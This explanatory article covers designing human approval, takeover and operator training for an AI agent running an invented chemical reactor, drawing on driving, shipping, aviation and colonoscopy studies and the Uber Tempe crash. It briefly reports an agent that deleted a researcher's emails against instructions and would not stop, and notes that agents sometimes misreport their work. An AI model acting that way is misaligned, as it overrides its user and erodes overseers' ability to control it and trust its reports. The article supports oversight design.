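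Human review can block harmful actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how the maintainer of an outside software project refused a harmful change from an agent the institute was testing. Maintainers are in a better position than most approvers because judging other people's proposals is part of their job and they gain nothing when an outside agent completes its task. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. In the invented plant, a shift supervisor without a production target could decide whether to approve unusually large feed increases.

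### Sorting the agent's actions

A designer therefore has to choose a small number of actions for people to approve. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. It has to check the forbidden list first, or a broadly worded permission could let a dangerous action through.

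The framework sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A plant also has to consider time, because waiting for an answer is itself a delay and can be more dangerous than the action. The following procedure uses all three:

1. List everything the agent can still do once the designer has removed the tools it doesn't need, including actions nobody expects it to take.
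2. For each action, write down whether anyone can undo it, the worst plausible result, and how long a person would have to decide.
3. Block any action that would weaken a safeguard or loosen the agent's own limits.
4. Let the agent take small, reversible actions within fixed limits.
5. If waiting for an answer could cause serious harm, give the action to an automatic safety system.
6. Send the remaining actions to a person, as plans or groups where possible. Ask about an action separately if it is both severe and irreversible.
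7. Count the requests in a normal shift and in a bad one. If there are too many to read, change the limits or the grouping.

For the invented reactor, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Worst plausible result | Time to decide | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read instruments and draft a plan | Nothing to undo | A misleading plan | No limit | No approval |
| Adjust the cooling slightly | Yes, within minutes | Slow overheating if many cuts add up | Minutes to hours | No approval within limits on each change and on the total |
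| Raise the feed | Only partly, because added feed stays in the vessel | Overheated batch, with the trip as a backup | Tens of minutes | One approval for the whole plan |
| Pump the finished batch into a shared storage tank | No | A bad batch contaminates the tank | Hours | Separate approval |
| Add a chemical that stops the reaction | No | A ruined batch, but waiting could be far worse | Seconds to minutes | Automatic trip, without approval |
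| Change the trip settings or the agent's own limits | Yes, if anyone notices | Loss of the last safeguard | No limit | Blocked |

The large cooling changes are missing from the table because the operator chooses those and doesn't merely approve them.

A designer can sort actions too coarsely or too finely. If every cooling change counted as dangerous, the operator would again face hundreds of approval requests. If the designer wrote a separate rule for every valve position, someone would have to update them whenever the plant changed.

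Commercial agents already use more than yes-or-no approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive websites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agents can hand an action back to the person to change its details before it goes ahead. A reactor operator could use the same option to accept a feed increase but halve its size.

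### Approving plans, limits and groups

The "raise feed" plan increases the feed in steps of 2 percent, so an increase of 10 percent would need at least five approvals if the agent asked about each step. Instead, the operator can approve the whole plan once, including the readings that will make the agent stop. The approval covers only that plan, so the agent has to ask again before taking larger steps or continuing past a stopping point.

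Claude Code users readily reject plans, which suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. But engineers using a programming system called HULA rejected fewer. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that they approved 82 percent of the plans HULA successfully generated, and notes that approving a plan doesn't show how carefully anyone read it. A list of steps also doesn't show which steps rest on guesses, so the reactor plan should come with a list of its unchecked assumptions.

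Confirming an agent's work at intermediate points can also save time on long tasks. In a 48-person experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), it reduced completion time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end. These results do not show whether people caught dangerous mistakes.

The designer can also have people approve limits on what an agent may do, instead of each action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific-computing software in which an agent edits files freely inside the user's project folders but has to ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that a file outside those folders might control the agent's permissions.

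For the reactor, the agent needs a limit on the total change in cooling as well as on each change, because the invented accident consisted of small changes that were all within bounds. Suppose it must ask before it takes the flow more than 1 kg/s below the level the operator last approved. It would have stopped to ask at 5 kg/s, when the heat balance would have put the reactor at 66 °C and the sensor showed 65 °C. An operator might still dismiss a difference of one degree and approve a further cut. But the operator would have faced one question instead of 20 approvals, and it would have come before the two-degree heat-balance alarm, which goes off at about 4.3 kg/s.

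Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

Yan's experiment also provides the best evidence against relying on approved limits. One group of participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (40 percent), while people who decided on every action separately blocked 60 percent. The rule-setting group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They felt about as much in control as the other groups.

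Some of the experiment's participants joined this group without random assignment, and most of the group's rules set no limit. The experiment therefore shows little about firm numerical limits, but it is a good reason not to let each operator set the limits alone at the start of a shift. At the invented plant, engineers and experienced operators should set them together, and they should not settle disagreements by choosing "ask".

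Grouping related actions is a third way to reduce the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so the person can judge how they fit together. This suits documents and code, which people can still correct after the agent has changed them. In a plant, the operator has to see the grouped actions before the agent takes them. For example, an agent preparing the reactor for cleaning could present its valve movements as one sequence on a drawing of the pipes. A group should contain only actions with similar consequences. If the sequence includes pumping the batch into the storage tank, that step needs its own approval, because an operator could easily overlook it among fifteen harmless valve movements.

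### Requests that people can judge

With so few requests left, each can contain more information. "Set cooling valve to 41 percent" describes the agent's action but not its effect. A better request would include that the cooling flow will fall below 5 kg/s, that it was 6 kg/s on Monday, that the agent wants to cut it because of a reading from one unchecked sensor, and that the heat balance suggests a temperature one degree higher. It would also include whether the operator can reverse the change, how long that would take, and what the agent will do if nobody answers.

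Explanations help only if they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations made people rely less on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An operator can compare two temperatures at a glance, but would have to redo much of the agent's work to check a page of reasoning.

The operator's answer can also be ambiguous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If the operator refuses a cut in cooling, the agent might propose a slightly smaller one two minutes later. A second button could rule out further cuts until a technician has checked the sensor, so the operator would have to refuse only once.

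Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve only out of fatigue. The reactor agent should therefore keep asking about feed increases even after the operator has approved 30 in a row.

### Making people think before they approve

Designers can also make approval harder on purpose. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think about it. Clinicians have long used such features, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

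Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away. The forcing functions made others choose an ingredient before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

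When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away picked the right ingredient in 8 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for people with a forcing function and 49 percent for people without AI. The forcing functions therefore removed only part of the harm done by a wrong suggestion. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Across all questions, people with a forcing function (57 percent) did about as well as those who saw the suggestion straight away (56 percent), and both groups did better than people without AI (42 percent).

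People found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the better people did when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to like and trust the system. A plant that chose the approval screen its operators liked best could therefore easily choose the least effective one. The forcing designs most helped people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental tasks.

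*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on something closer to an agent's plan. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before deciding, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only against the group that considered changed steps, not against the group that had no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than having no questions. Participants rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful,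 although that group accepted the most faulty drafts.

The evidence is too weak to make forcing functions a main safeguard, and using them on every request would create a new kind of fatigue. But trying them on the one or two irreversible decisions in a shift would take little effort. For example, before the reactor agent recommends pumping a batch into the shared tank, the operator could look at the laboratory result and record whether the batch is fit to store. If the agent's recommendation conflicts with that judgement, the pump can't start until the difference is resolved. The plant can compare these judgements with how the batches turn out, and drop the extra step if it makes no difference.

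## Planning for takeover when the agent fails or reaches its limits

Approval protects the reactor only while the agent is working properly. If the agent breaks down, misreads the plant's state or meets conditions it can't handle, the operator has to take over its task and may not have enough time to do so.

Takeover has five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, regains an understanding of the process, diagnoses the cause, decides what to do and acts. A designer can add up the time these steps take and compare it with the time available:

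margin = time until harm − (notice + understand + diagnose + decide + act)

The last step ends when the action has taken effect, not when the operator touches the controls. If the margin is negative, the operator will be too late even if every decision is right.

### A ten-minute limit

Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor sticks at a low reading and the agent cuts the cooling. After ten minutes, the reaction will produce heat faster than full cooling can remove it. The calculation below leaves out the automatic trip and other protections to show what an operator could do alone. One operator has just been adjusting the cooling by hand, while the other has spent the past hour on permits and phone calls. Both increase the cooling and stop the feed, because extra cooling alone would work too slowly. All the times are invented.

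| Step | Engaged operator (minutes) | Passive operator (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Regain an understanding of the reactor | 0.5 | 3 |
| Diagnose the stuck sensor | 1.5 | 3 |
| Decide what to do | 0.5 | 1 |
| Act, and wait for the action to work | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **6.5** | **15** |
| **Margin** | **+3.5** | **−5** |

The passive operator is out of practice and so also needs longer for the last step.

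An alarm might cut this operator's noticing time from 4 minutes to 30 seconds. The total would fall to 11.5 minutes, which is still too long. If the display also showed the reactor's state and the likely cause, the operator might save another 3 minutes, which would bring the total to 8.5 minutes and leave a margin of 1.5 minutes.

These are times for typical operators, but a plant has to plan for slow ones. Timing the whole sequence in a simulator and looking at the slowest totals is better than adding up the slowest time anyone took for each step. That sum would be too long, because the same person is rarely slowest at all five.

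### How long takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover come from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from the event that made takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

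The longest takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with more time generally used it, for example to check their mirrors, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily bad. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average, which was a less useful delay.

Drivers were also about a second faster on their second takeover. Most of the studies tested people under several conditions, so many participants had practised and knew what might happen, whereas a reactor operator may go months without a takeover. The averages also leave out people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much time would be safe.

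Touching the controls is only the first step in taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and distinguished the moment when drivers are physically ready, such as when their hands are back on the wheel, from their first conscious input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. The time drivers take to get their hands on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

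A driver can make a conscious input and still control the car badly. In some of the experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers with little time to take over responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard.

Liang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much longer drivers need for good control than for a first input. The studies they list recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. On average, drivers made their first conscious input after 2.65 seconds, which left a buffer of 6 seconds for the rest of the manoeuvre. By this estimate, the first input comes less than a third of the way through the time a driver needs. The buffer could well be too short, because eight of the ten studies behind it recommended the longest time they had tested or a longer one.

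Ships give a better idea of takeover in a slow process. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*). The captains said that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, though some needed as long as 10 minutes. In the most stressful call they could remember, they took an average of 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available. That left 5 minutes for the decision and the manoeuvre, which takes time because large ships turn slowly.

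These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which a control-room operator wouldn't need to make. But a captain called to the bridge has a colleague there who has been watching and can explain the problem.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 gamers and ship's navigators supervised simulated ships and had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. They did worse with the shorter time, with three ships instead of one, and without a decision aid. Watching passively for 30 minutes instead of 5 affected their boredom but had only a minor effect on their performance. This is some evidence against the large gap between the two invented operators, but half an hour of boredom in an experiment is a weak test of the effects of months of uneventful shifts.

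### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber driver was supervising the car, a modified Volvo, from behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

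| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle. | Has just looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that the object will stay out of the car's path. | Is still looking down. |
| 2.6 | Classifies the pedestrian as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. | Is still looking down. |
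| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert. | Looks up about one second before impact. |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. | Is looking at the road. |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has taken the wheel. | Starts to steer, at 39 mph. |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had the pedestrian in view for more than five seconds but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of her movement. Its designers also hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

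Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard while the driver took control, but nothing alerted the driver. If the system then calculated that its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, it didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

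The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The NTSB also blamed the pedestrian's decision to cross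 there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and the state's weak oversight of testing.

The driver broke a clear rule against using a phone, and paying attention would probably have prevented the death. But the NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in a self-driving car. Uber had made her attention the main safeguard in a job that tends to reduce attention, and had switched off the automatic braking that could have compensated for a lapse.

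Even an alert at the moment the system identified the emergency would not have been enough. It would have given the driver 1.2 seconds, but drivers in the 2019 meta-analysis took 2.72 seconds on average to begin responding. Only automatic braking could have helped at that point.

### Announced handover and silent failure

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This was an announced handover, in which the automation requests a takeover. In a silent failure, the automation makes no request, and the person has to discover the problem. The fatal failure was silent to the driver until a fifth of a second before the crash.

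Experiments probably understate this difference. In the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers took over only 0.58 seconds faster on average with a takeover request than without one. But drivers without a request usually had an obvious hazard in front of them, and the average excludes those who never reacted. Veitch and colleagues tested both kinds of event but always put the announced one first, so participants were probably already alert when they had to find a problem themselves.

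In the invented plant, the source of the alarm depends on what has gone wrong:

| Failure | What can raise the alarm |
|---|---|
| The agent approaches a known limit, such as a fully open cooling valve. | The agent, several minutes ahead |
| The agent crashes or loses its connection. | A separate timer that expects a regular signal from the agent |
| The agent runs on a false temperature reading. | The heat-balance alarm |
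| Something goes wrong that no alarm covers. | Only the operator |

The timer wouldn't detect a false reading, because the agent would keep sending its signal and writing reassuring summaries. When no alarm covers a failure, there is no upper limit on how long the operator could take to notice it. In the original accident, the sensor had been fouling for days. Operators in a simulator took 4 minutes, but they expected trouble, so a designer can't use their time as the allowance for noticing such a failure. Independent checks are valuable because they alert operators to failures that would otherwise give no warning.

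### Designing the handover

The designer starts by writing down the conditions in which the agent may do its task. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. For the reactor agent, they might include a maximum feed, a minimum reserve of cooling capacity, and a temperature sensor reading that agrees with the heat balance. Conventional software, not the agent, should check that these conditions are met.

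Uber's software prevented its cars from driving themselves outside the mapped routes, but left the driver to judge whether the weather was suitable. Uber's list of limits didn't mention that the system couldn't anticipate people crossing away from marked crossings, even though drivers routinely met such pedestrians and Uber trained them for this. Designers therefore need to ask what the agent can't do, as well as where it has worked so far.

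Clear limits also help people detect silent failures. The University of York's *Boundaries of autonomy* describes a project that set operating limits for autonomous ships near the coast and showed how operators on shore could detect and diagnose dangerous deviations in time to act. An operator can see that a ship has crossed a limit without knowing why its software took it there.

Next, the designer decides how early to warn the operator. Liang and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. If the passive reactor operator needs 8.5 minutes with a good alarm and display, and the designer adds a 3-minute buffer, the warning should come 11.5 minutes before harm. The agent could warn that early if the river water were slowly warming and the cooling valve were opening further every hour, but not if a sensor suddenly stuck and left only 10 minutes.

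A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may think a very early takeover request is a false alarm. Showing the operator how much cooling capacity remains, and when it will run out, would make the reason for an early warning clear.

The handover itself should come with a short statement of the reactor's condition and of any actions still pending. For example:

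> The temperature sensor is stuck. The heat balance gives a temperature of 74 °C, and it is rising. The cooling valve is held at its present setting. The feed increase is cancelled, and the transfer to the storage tank is on hold. There are nine minutes left to act.

When an operator takes over, the agent may still have actions pending elsewhere. If the operator takes over the cooling valve while the agent keeps raising the feed, they will work against each other. Software outside the agent should suspend the pending actions. It should also write the handover statement from the instruments and the log, because agents sometimes misreport their own work.

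The captains' answers suggest that alarms alone are a poor way to hand over. Of the 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's messages and alarms effective. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a concept paper, proposes a display that appears automatically with an alarm and shows a remote operator only the information needed to catch up.

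If the agent has only reached a limit, it can hand over in stages. For example, it might hand over the cooling first and keep controlling the feed until the operator is ready to take that too. But if the agent has been relying on a false reading, it should immediately lose control of everything that depends on that reading. In either case, an operator who clicks "accept" has only begun to take over, so the valve should stay under automatic protection until the instruments show that the operator has the temperature under control.

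### A fallback that needs nobody

The operator may be slow, ill or out of the room, so the reactor needs a way to reach a safe state without anyone's help. For self-driving cars, this safe state is called a minimal risk condition, and it often means stopping the car. Uber's system had a partial fallback, which sounded a second alert and gradually slowed the car if the driver ignored an announced handover. In the Tempe emergency, however, the system relied on the driver.

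The safe state to fall back to depends on the process. A stopped car is usually safer than a moving one, unless it is on a level crossing. A chemical reactor keeps heating up if its controls freeze, so its fallback has to stop the feed, open the cooling valve fully and, if that isn't enough, add the chemical that stops the reaction.

The fallback also needs time to work. If stopping the feed and restoring the cooling take 3 minutes, the trip has to act within 7 minutes to meet the ten-minute limit. A designer might set it to act after about 6 minutes. With the good alarm and display, the passive operator would start to act after 4.5 minutes, which leaves a chance to save the batch before the trip. An operator's action alone should not delay the trip, since it may have been the wrong action.

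The takeover plan must not depend on a connection to the operator, because a remote operator can't take over once the connection is lost. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson studied an emergency exercise on an uncrewed river ferry that combined a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and the loss of the link to shore.

### When a person is not a credible safeguard

People can take over very well when the conditions are right. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* gives the example of US Airways Flight 1549, whose pilots had only minutes to act after birds disabled both engines in 2009. They landed on the Hudson River, and the article credits this partly to decades of work on cockpit design and simulator training. The pilots also needed hardly any time to notice the problem, because losing both engines just after take-off is obvious.

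For other hazards, the time budget shows that a plant shouldn't rely on its operator. This is the case if:

- the slowest operators need longer than the time until harm
- nothing but the operator's own attention would reveal the failure in time
- the operator has no action that would work in the time left
- several processes could need the same operator at once

Companies may be especially tempted to overlook the last of these. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that one person will probably oversee several ships on long ocean crossings. Suppose one engaged operator in the invented plant supervises two reactors, and both lose cooling at once. The operator spends 3.5 minutes on the first reactor before acting, then another 3.5 minutes on the second. If the action needs 3 minutes to work, the second reactor is safe after exactly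 10 minutes. Even an engaged operator then has no margin, compared with 3.5 minutes when supervising one reactor.

A plant with a negative margin can install an automatic safeguard or slow the hazard. If keeping less unreacted material in the vessel extended the time until harm from 10 minutes to 20, even the passive operator, who needs 15 minutes, would have 5 to spare. The extra time would not help if the operator never noticed the failure.

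## Keeping operators skilled and alert over months and years

A takeover plan works only if the operator can still diagnose a fault and cool the reactor by hand. But experienced operators can lose skills they no longer use, and newcomers who have only worked with the agent may never acquire them. Even a skilled operator's attention can also fade within a shift. Breaks can restore attention but don't build skills, so a plant has to address skill and attention separately.

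### Doctors who use AI to find growths

The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The system switched on or off according to the date, so doctors had its help only on some days.

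*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

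The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the later group also had a higher proportion of men, who have more adenomas than women. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences between the patients remained, and points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the season and longer-term trends to the possible causes.

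A heavier workload may also explain the decline. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Consistent with this, Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reports that with the AI switched on, the doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below their unaided rate before it arrived. That difference is small enough to be chance, but earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 points. Something besides a loss of unaided skill may therefore have lowered detection that winter.

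A change of habit is also more plausible than a loss of skill in three months, because the doctors had decades of experience and were still doing almost half of their examinations unaided. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking growths. Doctors who had got used to waiting for the marker might search less thoroughly without it.

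Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding one, from before AI to after it, runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

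Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using AI, because the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect could still persist at a plant that runs its agent every day. The two studies also measured different things. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed in Poland, so the Polish doctors may mainly have missed smaller growths that the Norwegian study didn't count.

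The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because its doctors kept using AI throughout. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors tend to improve with experience, which could have hidden a small loss. Together, the three studies make deskilling a reasonable concern but not an inevitable result of using AI.

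### Skills that newcomers never learn

The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI and 39.5 percent while they used it. When they later worked without it, the figure was 36.3 percent, but after adjustment for differences between patients this was no better than at the start. The AI improved their results while they used it, but the trial detected no lasting gain in skill. It could have missed a modest one, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

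These doctors had all learned the basics without AI, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the first day, as an operator hired after the reactor agent is introduced might. The cautious policy is for newcomers to learn to run the reactor unaided, in a simulator and then under supervision, before they supervise the agent. That way, they will have the skill that the plant later tries to maintain.

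### What pilots remember

Skills don't all fade at the same rate. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the display that shows which control movements to make. The 16 pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly intact.

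They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended too low. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

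The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings for them. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A reactor operator with a fouled temperature sensor could likewise notice that a reading looks odd but keep acting on it.

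Casner and colleagues didn't test these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. But Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same pattern in a 1971 study, in which they trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills lasted well if people had learned them thoroughly, while memory for procedures and other thinking skills deteriorated significantly.

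Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulated flights made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. The correlation is consistent with that, but people whose minds wander may navigate worse for other reasons.

Bainbridge's argument about practice emphasised manual control. These results suggest that the reactor operator may need more practice at working out which instrument is wrong than at operating the cooling valve by hand.

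### Practice, rotation and breaks

The most direct remedy for disuse is regular work without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this but haven't tested it. Evidence that skills fade without use supports the recommendation indirectly, and handing tasks back to people during a shift has improved their monitoring in the short term. For the reactor, unaided work should include deciding whether the readings agree, with the agent's summary hidden. If the operator only turns the valve while the agent interprets the instruments, the operator doesn't practise interpretation, which fades sooner than the skill of turning the valve.

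A simulator lets operators practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to try in the plant. But in Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings during their airline's regular training did no better with such faults than those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. A reactor operator who meets the same stuck sensor every year may learn to recognise that exercise without getting better at diagnosis. The instructor should therefore vary the fault and its timing, and sometimes include no fault.

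Operators may not always need a full copy of the control room for this practice. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that simulators on ordinary computers can help maintain pilots' thinking skills. A reactor operator could likewise practise diagnosing faults from recorded plant data on an ordinary computer, and use the full simulator to practise takeovers.

Training in how the agent fails prepares operators for errors they may not expect even if they understand the reactor well, such as a confidently worded summary based on a false reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. There is less evidence for this than for practising the job itself, and Kirwan warned that training doesn't easily cure automation bias. Teaching operators about the agent's failures is still worth doing because it is cheap and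 the plant can base it on the agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people both between jobs and between versions of the same job with and without AI. Doctors at the Polish and Japanese hospitals in effect tried the second kind, since they alternated between aided and unaided examinations. Detection held up in Japan but fell in Poland, so alternation doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills. Moving between jobs can relieve boredom, but an operator who returns to the reactor after a week elsewhere needs time to learn its current condition.

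Breaks have the best experimental support as a way to maintain attention within a shift. In Mackworth's clock experiments, a half-hour rest fully restored detection. Breaks don't restore lost skill, however. Operators also can't leave the reactor unattended, so a break requires a second qualified person and a proper handover. Mitchell and colleagues suggest dividing long periods of supervision between several people for the same reason.

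### How often to practise and who pays

No single practice interval suits every skill. Pilots may fly by visual rules without passengers after almost two years without flying, but flying by instruments requires practice within the past six months. The 1971 study suggests that even six months may be too long for thinking skills, which had deteriorated after four months. But Casner and colleagues also cite anaesthesia research by Boet and colleagues, in which complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one realistic simulator session.

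For the invented reactor, a reasonable starting schedule might be:

| Practice | How often | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the cooling by hand | At least ten minutes each shift | Keeps the operator familiar with how the reactor is responding now |
| Diagnose a fault from recorded data, without the agent | Every month | Thinking skills fade sooner than manual ones |
| Take over in the full simulator, with an unfamiliar fault | Every three months | Shorter than the four months after which pilots' thinking skills had deteriorated |
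| Study the agent's recent mistakes | After every significant update | Earlier experience of the agent may no longer apply |

The plant can lengthen an interval if operators perform just as well at the end of it, and shorten it if they don't.

Practice costs money, and people have long looked for cheap ways to maintain rarely used skills. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that the problem has troubled system developers for decades, especially in the military, where a soldier may train for a task that never comes up.

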